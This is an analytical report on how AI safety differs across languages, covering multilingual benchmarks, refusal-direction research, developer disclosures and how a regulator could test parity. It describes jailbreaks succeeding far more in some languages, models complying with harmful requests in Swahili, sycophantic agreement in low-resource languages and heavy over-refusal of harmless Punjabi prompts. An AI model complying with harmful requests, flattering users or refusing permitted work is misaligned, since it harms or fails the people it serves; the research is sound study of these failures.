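The 87 percent figure measures disagreement between languages, not how often models are unsafe. If a model politely declines a question in Hindi and gives a harmless answer in Tamil, the labels disagree even though both responses are safe. Agreement across 12 languages is also a very strict test. If a model had an independent 85 percent chance of giving its usual type of answer in each language, all 12 answers would match only about 14 percent of the time (0.85¹²). On a less strict measure of consistency, individual models scored between 58 and 85 percent.

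The share of unsafe answers is more informative, and it varied widely between models. It was 1 percent for Grok-3 and 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, but 45.5 percent for Mistral 7B and 49.5 percent for Qwen 1.5, two small and much older open models. Including those two in an average makes the field look less safe than the products most people use.

*IndicSafe* reports that answers in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe, while those in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi were more often refusals or ambiguous. In the worst case, Mistral 7B refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi, so its main fault for Punjabi speakers may be that it is not useful.

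Part of the ambiguity may come from the test. The researchers cut off each answer at 200 tokens, the fragments a model divides text into. Many models split South Asian scripts into more tokens than English, so some answers probably ended before reaching the main point.

### General harms and regional rules

Leading models recognise general kinds of harm about equally well in major languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) evaluated seven models, five of them on text in 18 languages. In the multilingual part, the models judged whether prompts and responses were safe, as a guardrail does, and were not asked to answer harmful requests themselves.

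The researchers used one test of general harms and another based on the regulations of countries where each language is spoken. They scored the models from 0 to 1. A model scored high if it caught most unsafe text and flagged little safe text. These are the average scores for judging prompts.

| Model | General harms | Regional rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 0.69 |
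| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

On general harms, GPT-5.2 scored 0.88 in English and at least 0.84 in every other language. Most models did far worse on regional rules, but language was not the main reason. Even in English, Doubao's score fell from 0.87 on general harms to 0.39 on regional rules. The models seem to have learned a general idea of harm but not what particular countries prohibit, which supports the case for local tests even in languages that models handle well.

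The even scores on general harms are limited evidence that models are equally safe across languages. All 18 languages are widely used in print and online, and they include no African language apart from Arabic. A model can also recognise that a text is harmful and still write something like it when asked. In a separate part of the same work, the researchers tried 30 jailbreaking methods. Under one, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe responses 97 percent of the time in English and 3 percent in Chinese.

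### How refusals carry over from English

Safety tuning in English protects a Swahili speaker only if the model connects a harmful request in Swahili with the refusals it learned in English. Researchers can look for this connection inside the model. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, which it updates at each stage. Researchers average these lists for harmful English requests and subtract the average for safe ones. The difference, called the refusal direction, points from safe requests towards harmful ones. In earlier experiments, refusals depended largely on this one direction.

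*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, published in August 2026, looked for the English refusal direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers worked with open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They calculated an equivalent arrow for each African language and measured how much of the English arrow it retained:

Retained share = (English arrow · local arrow) / (English arrow · English arrow) × 100

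The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. In an invented example with two numbers per list, the English arrow is (10, 0) and the Hausa arrow is (1, 8). The retained share is (10 × 1 + 0 × 8) / (10 × 10 + 0 × 0), or 10 percent. The model in this example still distinguishes harmful Hausa requests from safe ones, because the Hausa arrow is long, but that arrow points almost entirely in a direction that safety tuning never linked to refusing.

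The real figures were mostly below 10 percent, and some were negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27 percent. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused harmful requests more reliably in Swahili than in the other three languages. In a Mistral model, where the Swahili figure was about −7 percent, they found a fluent, grammatical Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so the model had evidently understood the request.

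For Amharic, these figures may partly reflect how the models break its script into fragments. Experiments that alter a model provide stronger evidence than such correlations. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers edited a small set of a model's internal values so that it represented harmful requests in low-resource languages more like the harmful requests it already handled safely. Attacks in those languages then succeeded less often, and the model's general reasoning hardly changed. If the model had failed to link the two kinds of request only because of poor language skills, the edit should not have worked so well.

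A second reason safety can fail is that the model understands a language poorly. A model that has seen little Twi may not understand a harmful request well enough to refuse it. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using a different unsafe behaviour, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is false or harmful. The researchers tested six open models in 38 languages. They wrote one agreeable and one safe reply to each prompt, then calculated which reply each model was more likely to give.

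All six models favoured the agreeable reply more often in languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced ones. The gap ranged from 11 points in Llama 3.1 to 36 points in Sarvam-M, an Indian model. It was no smaller on dangerous subjects. In Qwen 2.5, it was 18 points on neutral topics such as entertainment and 20 points on topics such as drug use and illegal activity.

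Sarvam-M showed no penalty in the group of low-resource languages that included those its developers had trained it for, but it had the largest gap of all in the languages they had not covered. Shah and colleagues conclude that training coverage matters more than model size. However, their largest model had only 24 billion parameters, so they could not test whether much larger models avoid the problem. They also measured which of two replies each model preferred, rather than answers the models wrote themselves. In a language a model was barely trained on, that preference may partly reflect which reply contains more familiar fragments.

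Lemofouet and colleagues report that fine-tuning a safety-tuned model on a new language sometimes damages its safeguards, even when the new data is harmless. A local team that adapts an open model to Hausa could therefore make it better at Hausa but less safe, unless they repeat some of the safety work.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which models they tested. Research on African languages mostly uses small open models, because researchers can inspect them and afford to run them. The Stanford researchers used commercial models, but mostly the cheaper versions. Both sets of results may overstate the safety gap between languages in the strongest products, but they may still be a fair guide to the gap in models that a charity or local business can afford to deploy.

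Translation is another source of disagreement. In the Stanford test, translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how much harder individual requests became in another language, but bad translations were common among the most extreme cases. One translator turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers found problems in 11 percent of the translations they checked, although native speakers had supposedly translated the whole set. Translation quality probably matters more in languages with weaker translation software and fewer translators, which would explain why Migone had more trouble separating the effect of translation from that of safety.

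Even an accurate translation may be the wrong test. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests with unusually large safety gaps between languages and judged that 12 contained an idea foreign to the culture or had changed in force. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that locally adapted prompts exposed failures in open models that direct translations of the same prompts missed.

Researchers also differ in how they treat incoherent answers. In the joint test, a model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. It replied with a jumble of Telugu and English that included the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The answer revealed nothing private, but only by accident.

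Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in one language, refuses 70, answers 20 with gibberish and helps with 10. Its failure rate is 30% if every response other than a refusal counts as a failure, but 10% if only harmful help counts.

| Treatment of gibberish | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 90% |
| Counted as unsafe | 70% |
| Left out | 87.5% |

Depending on how a study counts unusable answers, the same model could look nearly as safe in another language as in English, or much less safe. The Stanford researchers left out invalid answers, which were only 0.7 percent of the total. The safety institutes added a "not applicable" label partway through their work. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) recommends separating real refusals from excuses about language difficulties and from unusable answers, because a simple grader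 counts all three as harmless.

Finally, the tests use different kinds of requests. Some use tricks that few ordinary people would attempt, others ask bluntly for help with crimes, and *IndicSafe* mixes hateful claims and rumours with harmless questions. These differences can greatly affect the results. Grok was among the safest models in *IndicSafe* but the least safe model family in the Stanford test, where it did worse in English than in Bengali. Under one particular attack, it did far worse in Chinese than in English. The tests also used different versions of Grok, but no single number could describe how safe it is in each language.

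Safety can also differ between languages when models use tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested ten models that could fetch web pages. On average, the models agreed to fetch the page for 46.9 percent of harmful requests in English and 67.4 percent in other languages. Every model had a higher rate in the other languages. Translating only the web pages made no consistent difference. A chatbot whose written answers are equally safe in two languages might therefore act less safely in one of them when it has tools.

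### Capability and safety

Leading models now answer knowledge questions almost as well in many other languages as they do in English. Anthropic publishes its current models' scores on a translated knowledge test as a percentage of each model's English score.

| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
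| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 87.0% |

The most capable model has nearly closed the gap in Yoruba, while the smallest still loses 13 percent. This gives some support to the view that safety will even out as models improve, since a model that is better at Yoruba is more likely to recognise a dangerous request. It also suggests that any remaining gap will mostly affect people who use cheaper models.

But greater capability in a language does not always make a model safer in it. If it did, English would nearly always be the safest language, and it was not for Grok or for the privacy questions in the joint test. The Mistral model that complied with a harmful request in good Swahili was capable enough in the language but failed to refuse. Greater ability can even make a failure worse, because clear instructions for something dangerous are more useful than garbled ones.

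A gap that makes little difference on a knowledge test can still matter for safety. If a model failed on 1 in 100 harmful requests in English and did 1.5 percentage points worse in Yoruba, it would fail two and a half times as often in Yoruba. Anthropic's table cannot show whether Fable 5.2 has such a safety gap.

### Differences in tone and caution

A model's answers may differ between languages in the values they reflect as well as in how harmful they are. In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of the values in Claude's answers across the 20 languages people use most on its website. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, reports that the company analysed more than 300,000 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May and placed the answers on four scales: warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, candour against simply carrying out the task, and deference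 against caution.

Answers varied most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. Answers in Arabic were warmer, with more polite phrases, humour and affirmation, while answers in Dutch were franker about possible shortcomings. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, models also differed systematically. Opus 4.7, for example, gave unprompted warnings about risks more often than the other models.

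None of this proves that Claude is less safe in Arabic. A warm answer can still include advice to see a doctor about chest pain, and many Arabic speakers may prefer it. The four scales also capture only about 15 percent of the remaining variation. But a test that counts only harmful answers would not detect that a model gives fewer unprompted warnings in one language than in another. The refugee who received a list of herbal remedies needed such a warning, and a model that tends towards reassurance may be less likely to give it.

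### Measuring the gap for ordinary users

Existing research shows that large safety gaps can occur between languages, especially in small models, under attack and in languages with little training data, but not how often current products harm ordinary people who write in Hausa instead of English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which an open model recommended toxic local products in Hausa as safe for people, but one case is not enough to tell how common such answers are. Commercial chatbots have been scrutinized less in this way. In one exception, four major platforms showed weaker safeguards against antisemitism in Persian than in English across 800 responses, as Israel National News reported in *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026).

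A study that settled how safety differs between languages would start from what people actually ask. Developers could draw a random sample of anonymised conversations in each language, as Anthropic did in its work on values, and pick out those involving health, law, violence, self-harm or other risks. For languages with too few conversations, researchers could pay native speakers to write down questions they have had. The sample should include legitimate requests, so that over-refusal counts as a failure.

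The researchers would then need two comparisons. The first would measure how evenly the model treats the same request. Bilingual speakers would rewrite each request naturally in English and in the other language, so that any difference in the answers came from the language. The second would measure how well the model protects each group in practice. It would use each group's own questions unchanged, because people in Kano and Chicago face different dangers.

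Testers would run every request several times through the finished product, with its guardrails and tools switched on, using both the best model and the one free users get. Two native speakers would grade each answer for the seriousness of any harm, missing warnings and needless refusals, and would separately label answers that make no sense. A knowledge test of the same models in the same languages would help show whether a failure came from poor understanding or from a missing refusal.

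Comparing safety between languages requires a large sample of requests because serious failures are now fairly rare in the best models. Researchers need about 430 requests in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10 and 5 percent, and about 2,300 to have the same chance with rates of 2 and 1 percent. Repeating the same 430 requests five times would not be enough, because repetition shows how consistently a model handles those requests, not how it handles others.

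The result should also account for how often risky requests arise. Suppose 1,000 in every million conversations involve a medical danger, and the model fails on 2 percent of them in English and 5 percent in Hausa. It would give 20 dangerous answers per million conversations in English and 50 in Hausa. If Hausa speakers asked three times as many such questions because they had fewer doctors to turn to, the Hausa figure would be 150. Hausa speakers would then receive 7.5 times as many dangerous answers per conversation as English speakers, even though the model's failure rate would be only 2.5 times as high.

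## Where developers concentrate their safety work

According to the market-failure argument for a binding minimum, a company pays for safety work in a language only if enough people use it. If companies behave this way, user numbers should predict which languages they test, but they do so only partly.

AI companies do not publish their safety budgets by language, so the best public evidence is their system cards. These cards describe testing but contain little about tuning. A company may also work on languages it never reports, but buyers and regulators can judge it only by what it discloses.

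### Seven languages for Claude

Anthropic ran its main safety test for Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, according to the model's June 2026 card. Testers sent harmful requests in 16 policy areas, such as illegal substances, and legitimate requests on the same subjects to measure over-refusal. They ran every request with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins. Anthropic used the same languages and policy areas for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

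| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

Each figure combines all seven languages. When a score fell, Anthropic named the subjects responsible. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 scored about a percentage point lower than its predecessor, mainly because its advice on using illegal drugs more safely sometimes included specific doses. Fable 5.1 scored lower on illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence. Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Opus 5, and Anthropic again named illegal substances as the main reason. Anthropic did not say in any of these explanations whether the failures were concentrated in one language.

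Anthropic tests knowledge in many more languages than it tests safety. For Sonnet 5, it used one knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, another in 44, and a third in English and ten Indian languages, including Bengali. This is probably because knowledge tests are easier to grade. They are mostly multiple-choice, so a computer can mark a Yoruba answer by checking one letter. To grade a safety answer, a person or a model has to understand several paragraphs of Yoruba and judge whether they would help someone do harm.

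Anthropic may not run every safety test in all seven languages either. It also runs long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model towards harm, but it doesn't name any languages in its description of these tests.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a summary of a longer system card, concentrates on hacking, resistance to jailbreaks, whether the model stays within its instructions, and whether it can evade monitoring. It mentions no languages or countries. OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, some of which came from real use.

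Testing on real requests is sensible, but it can unintentionally concentrate safety work on the languages with the most users. Suppose Hausa makes up 0.05 percent of a chatbot's conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about five in Hausa. Testers need roughly 430 Hausa conversations to distinguish a 10 percent failure rate from a 5 percent one, which would require a random sample of about 860,000. They can avoid needing such a large sample by deliberately collecting more conversations in languages with few users.

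Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro contains a single figure for multilingual safety. That figure is the change from the previous model, and the card doesn't list the languages it covers. Gemini 3 Pro is a generation older than Google's current model, Gemini 4.

Two older papers went further. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reported how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests in each of eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta also reported that safety learned in English did not carry over easily to other languages, so it collected safety data in each language. The Chinese company DeepSeek translated its safety test into 50 languages and published the results with the 2025 version of its R1 paper.

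| Developer | Document | Languages in safety results | Results by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude cards, June to September 2026 | Seven | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra overview, September 2026 | None named | No |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro card, November 2025 | None named | No |
| Meta | Llama 3 paper, 2024 | Eight | Yes |
| DeepSeek | R1 paper, 2025 | 50 | Yes |

These documents differ in age and purpose, so the table does not rank current safety work. DeepSeek's list may also be longer because translated tests are cheaper, though they miss local dangers. But both papers show that developers can report safety by language. Meta and DeepSeek had released their models' weights for others to build on, which may have given them more reason to tell outside engineers where the models were weak.

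### Speakers, customers and tested languages

The table below compares Anthropic's seven languages with other widely spoken ones. The speaker numbers are rounded from 2025 estimates by the language catalogue Ethnologue and include second-language speakers. The usage column draws on Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In September 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of use and India for 7.2 percent. Brazil, Japan and South Korea followed with smaller shares, similar to one another.

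| Language | Speakers (millions) | Top-five country for Claude use | Safety results from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,530 | United States | Yes |
| Mandarin | 1,180 | None | Yes |
| Hindi | 610 | India | Yes |
| Spanish | 560 | None | No |
| Arabic | 335 | None | Yes |
| French | 310 | None | Yes |
| Bengali | 285 | None | No |
| Portuguese | 265 | Brazil | No |
| Russian | 255 | None | Yes |
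| Indonesian | 250 | None | No |
| Japanese | 125 | Japan | No |
| Korean | 80 | South Korea | Yes |
| Swahili | 80 or more | None | No |

Anthropic's choice of test languages follows speaker numbers fairly well. Its seven languages include five of the seven most spoken, all but Spanish and Bengali. But it also tests Korean, which has a seventh as many speakers as Spanish.

Claude's own usage predicts the list less well. Portuguese and Japanese are the main languages of two of the five countries that use Claude most, yet neither is on the list. Mandarin and Russian are on it, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China or Russia. Many people use these languages elsewhere, for example Mandarin in Taiwan and Russian in Kazakhstan, but those markets are much smaller.

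Country figures are an imperfect substitute for language figures, because many Indians write to chatbots in English. Anthropic evidently has better data, since its July study of Claude's values covered the 20 languages people use most on its website. Dutch was one of them, though Anthropic did not include it in the safety test.

### Why these seven

Anthropic does not explain its choice in the cards, so outsiders have to infer the reasons.

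A shortage of text cannot be the main reason for leaving Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese out of safety work, since they are among the best-documented languages in the world. Scarce data is a more plausible reason for leaving out Swahili, although Anthropic already tests models' knowledge in languages with even less text.

Revenue does not explain the list well either. Japan is a rich country that uses Claude heavily, and Anthropic chose Tokyo for its first Asian office. Customers who write in a neglected language also do not necessarily pay less. Business customers pay by the token, at $8 per million input tokens for the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company that sends Bengali text may pay more for the same content, because South Asian scripts often need more tokens.

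The languages a developer's staff speak probably affect which languages it tests most, because safety testing depends on people who can judge the answers. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts to see how each new model's behaviour has changed, which is much easier in a language they know. A company with several Korean speakers on its policy team might start with Korean. But Anthropic does not report which languages these experts speak, and a company of its size could easily hire graders for Spanish.

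Regulation could help explain why Korean is on the list. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, whereas Japan's 2025 law contains no penalties. However, the cards name California and the European Union as examples of places whose rules Anthropic follows, yet French is the only EU language on the list besides English, and German is missing. As Olofsson pointed out, the EU's AI Act does not generally require developers to report performance by language.

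Threat assessment explains the inclusion of Mandarin and Russian better than sales do. Someone in China or Russia may reach Claude despite the restrictions, and a hacker or propagandist can do harm in any country. Anthropic takes such threats seriously. In September it introduced a test of political manipulation in which simulated users try to adapt state propaganda for new audiences or profile dissidents. One outside firm spent about 74 hours trying to get hacking help from Fable 5.1, and another tried more than 6,700 prompts. But if threats alone decided which languages made the list, Farsi would be a much stronger candidate than French.

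Anthropic may also have wanted variety. The seven languages use six scripts: Latin, Arabic, Devanagari, Hangul, Chinese characters and Cyrillic. Testers might reasonably expect a model that handles English and French safely to do well in Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related to French and use the same alphabet. Indonesian and Swahili also use the Latin alphabet, but they are unrelated to French, and the research on Swahili gives little reason to assume that English safeguards work equally well in that language. Variety does not explain why Anthropic left out Bengali, which has its own script and more speakers than Russian.

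Anthropic most likely chose several very widely spoken languages, added others for variety or security, and then kept the list. Reusing languages makes it easier to compare models. But Anthropic changes other parts of its tests often enough that it warns readers that scores for older models differ between cards, so it could add a language too.

The missing languages matter for the case for regulation because Spanish and Portuguese, with hundreds of millions of speakers, should be far above the break-even point in the market-failure argument. If Anthropic does not test safety in them, the reason is more likely its priorities than the cost, and pressure from customers might be enough to change that. If it tests them privately, the problem is that it doesn't disclose the results. Fixing either problem would not help Hausa speakers much, because fixed costs may still be an obstacle in their language.

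### What a combined score can hide

Anthropic's combined scores could conceal a weak language even among the seven it tests. Suppose the company sent Sonnet 5 equal numbers of harmful requests in all seven languages and the model was harmless 98.5 percent of the time in six of them. The seventh would then have to score:

(7 × 96.65) − (6 × 98.5) = 85.55 percent

The failure rate in that language would be 14.45 percent, nearly ten times the 1.5 percent in the others, and the published average would be the same. Nothing suggests that Sonnet 5 is this weak in any language, but the average cannot rule it out.

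The weakest language's failure rate can be at most seven times the combined rate, which would happen if every failure occurred in that language.

| Model | Lowest possible score in one language, no system prompt | Lowest possible score in one language, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 76.6% | 94.4% |
| Opus 5 | 74.4% | 89.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 62.7% | 96.7% |

The claude.ai figures are fairly reassuring, at least for single harmful requests in these languages, but that depends on each language having an equal share of the test. If one language made up only 5 percent of the requests, Sonnet 5 could fail on 16 percent of that language's requests and still score 99.20 percent overall on claude.ai.

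A weakness in a single subject is even easier to miss. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If these were all the same size, a model could fail every request about illegal drugs in Hindi and its overall score would fall by less than 0.9 percentage points, a smaller drop than the one from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

Anthropic's 0.15-point margin of error for Sonnet 5 measures only the precision of the overall average, so it doesn't show how much scores differ between languages. But it suggests that Anthropic has enough data to publish a separate score for each language. If it is an ordinary 95 percent margin and the answers are independent, it implies about 55,000 answers, or nearly 8,000 per language, and each language's score would have a margin of about 0.4 points. Those margins would be wider if Anthropic ran the same requests several times, but probably still narrow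 enough to reveal a ten-point gap.

### Protections that depend on the country

People who write the same English sentence can get different protection depending on where they live. For example, the American crisis helpline number, 988, is useless to a suicidal person in London or Lagos. When a Verge reporter in London asked several chatbots for help in December 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable British services, but others suggested American ones or told the reporter to search for a number.

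Giving users the right crisis helpline costs less than fixing weak safety tuning. A company can buy or maintain a list of helplines and choose one based on the user's approximate location. Anthropic shows a crisis banner on claude.ai and gets its contacts from ThroughLine, a company that keeps verified helpline details for more than 170 countries. Adding a country costs little, so a rule requiring correct helplines everywhere would be easier to meet than one requiring equal safety in every language. But some countries have no reliable helpline, and an AI company cannot fix that by itself.

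Users who reach a model through another company's service may miss the protection that the developer's own system prompt provides. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately in long conversations about suicide and self-harm 63 percent of the time (±10 points) without a system prompt and 90 percent of the time (±6 points) with the one on claude.ai. Anthropic encourages other developers to add similar instructions, but a small charity running a health chatbot in Kenya may not know how. People who depend on local services could therefore get weaker protection than people who use claude.ai, even in English.

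Companies also introduce protections for children in some countries before others. In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to block their teenagers from chatting with its AI characters. It planned to start in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, so families in other countries where English is spoken, such as Ireland and Nigeria, would have to wait. In January 2026 Meta instead decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. This treated teenagers more equally by withdrawing the feature from all of them.

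Strict regulation can delay protection. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, but it delayed the European Union launch by several weeks to meet regional requirements. A uniform safety standard would need to allow such delays but limit how long they can last.

The social network X provides a clearer case of protection that varies by location. In early January 2026 many people used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to all users everywhere. It also blocked people from generating images of real people in bikinis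 or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal.

The cost of safety work cannot explain the second restriction. X had already built the block, and extending it to every country would have required little extra engineering. It apparently preferred to keep the feature wherever the law allowed it. A shared fund would not change a decision like that, but a legal duty could. Defenders of local standards might reply that countries may reasonably disagree about pictures of adults in swimwear. That reply is weak when the person pictured has not consented, since the resulting embarrassment and harassment do not depend on her country's laws.

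### The example of social media

Social media companies faced the same choices earlier, including where to assign staff. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, when millions of people in Myanmar already used the site. Facebook later admitted that it had been too slow to act against hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the army drove out of the country in 2017. It hired dozens of Burmese-speaking reviewers only after the violence had drawn international attention, although its user numbers in Myanmar had been growing for years.

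Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen released in 2021 suggest that Facebook gave its home market disproportionate attention. According to The New York Times, 87 percent of the time Facebook budgeted for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had only about 10 percent of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figure was incomplete because it excluded third-party fact-checkers, many of whom work in other countries.

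Politics and perceived danger also affected Facebook's priorities. In 2019 it sorted countries into tiers for protecting elections and put Brazil, India and the United States at the top. Brazil and India brought in much less money per user than Western Europe did, so revenue alone cannot explain the ranking. Like Anthropic's list of languages, the ranking seems to reflect a mixture of size, risk and attention.

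The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has since made this kind of allocation easier to see by requiring very large platforms to report how many human moderators they have for each official EU language. The first reports, published in late 2023, showed very different staffing at X and TikTok, although each had more than 100 million monthly users in the EU. The TikTok figures below are rounded.

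| Language | X moderators | TikTok moderators |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2,294 | 2,140 |
| German | 81 | 870 |
| French | 52 | 690 |
| Spanish | 20 | 470 |
| Italian | 2 | 440 |
| Polish | 1 | 210 |
| Dutch | 1 | 170 |

TikTok's staffing roughly followed population, with about nine German-speaking moderators per million people in Germany and Austria and six Polish-speaking moderators per million people in Poland. X had one moderator for Polish, although nearly 40 million people speak it. Both companies operated under the same law and had a similar number of users, so audience size did not determine how much protection users got.

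The number of moderators does not measure how well a company removes harmful posts, because English-speaking staff also handle posts from outside Europe, some moderators work in several languages, and software makes many of the decisions. An AI company would need different kinds of staff, because most chatbot conversations are private and nobody reviews each answer before the user sees it. It would still need people who can understand a complaint in Polish, tell whether the answer was dangerous and pass the problem to engineers.

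The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. A comparable rule for chatbots would make companies publish separate scores for each language, which they now combine. Like the act, it would cover only the EU's 24 official languages, which include Polish and Dutch but not Hausa, Bengali or Swahili.

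## Whether a minimum standard can be measured

A regulator must prove that a company missed a minimum safety standard before penalising it. The regulator would have to choose the harms to test, write prompts, collect a model's responses, grade them and compare the score with a pass mark, then repeat the test for the next version of the model. A company facing a fine could challenge any of these steps.

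Official guidance on testing is still limited. In early 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a draft guide to testing language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives step-by-step advice from institutes in nine countries and the European Union. However, it mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of whether they refuse harmful requests.

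### Choosing harms and writing prompts

The regulator first has to define each harm narrowly enough that two people reading the same response will usually agree on whether it contains that harm. "Dangerous medical advice" is too broad. "Recommends more than the maximum daily dose" is much easier to grade, although the maximum may differ between countries.

The definition also has to specify a place. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the Canadian team in the Singapore-led joint test translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by how they would affect Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts about malicious use invalid, partly because Canadian law applied.

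A standard that lists only official languages would miss much of what people write. *Lost in Localization* (2025) describes a safety test that includes Singlish, Singapore's everyday English, which borrows from Malay and several Chinese languages. The test scored commercial filters from 0 to 100, based on how much harmful text they caught and how often the text they flagged was harmful. Amazon's filter scored 71 on hateful Singlish but 27 on Singlish about self-harm. In the joint test, models also mixed languages in every language except English and French, so graders need a rule for a response that starts in Malay and ends in another language.

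### How many prompts a test needs

A test score is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about this many prompts:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a harmless response rate of 95 percent with a margin of one percentage point requires 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01², or about 1,825 prompts. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of prompts.

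Finding out whether a new version is worse than the old one means comparing two samples. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 92 percent, the tester needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03²

That comes to about 1,055 prompts per language for each version. A parity standard would need that many in each of the two languages it compares.

A test in 50 languages with 1,825 prompts each would produce 91,250 responses for every version of a model. If three people each spent two minutes on every response, grading would take 9,125 hours and cost about $164,000 at the $18 an hour used earlier to estimate the cost of a shared fund. A large developer could easily afford that. But if the regulator wanted the same precision for each of 11 kinds of harm, it would need about a million responses.

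These formulas assume that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the law is meant to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second is less certain, and it is the one that would matter for a law. If a test's 1,825 prompts were 365 situations, each worded in five ways, the margin could be as wide as 2.2 points instead of one.

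Similarly, if a tenth of the prompts were in a regional dialect, the overall score might be precise, but the score for that dialect would have a margin of error of about three points.

### Collecting the responses

The regulator should collect responses itself, through ordinary accounts, because companies' own reports can be wrong, as errors in broadband coverage maps have shown. It also has to decide how often to send each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from a small Llama model with the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt. A single run matched the majority 92.5 percent of the time, and three runs matched it 95 percent. The paper recommends at least three runs. Repeated runs would help most when a company disputes the verdict on a particular prompt. For estimating the overall rate, 1,825 different prompts sent once are more informative than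 608 sent three times.

Testing a commercial model also reveals the test questions to its developer, because each prompt passes through the developer's servers. The developer could train the model on the logged prompts and raise its score without making it any safer on new requests. A regulator could forbid this by contract, but writing new prompts for each round of testing would be more reliable.

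In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that keeps test data hidden from models until the evaluation (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*). A regulator could copy this method, but the programme does not yet test safety across languages. According to Defense One (2026), it will start with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

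### How grading errors can reverse a ranking

A regulator with 91,250 responses to grade would be tempted to use an automated judge. Researchers have rarely examined how well such judges work outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention automated judges, but only 33 of them used the judges to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of the 33 relied on a single judge, and researchers tended to trust its verdicts too much.

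A judge can make an AI system look safer in the language where it is less safe. In an invented example, a judge correctly passes 95 percent of acceptable responses in both language A and language B. It catches 60 percent of unacceptable responses in A but only 20 percent in B, perhaps because it understands B poorly.

| Out of 1,000 responses | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 900 | 800 |
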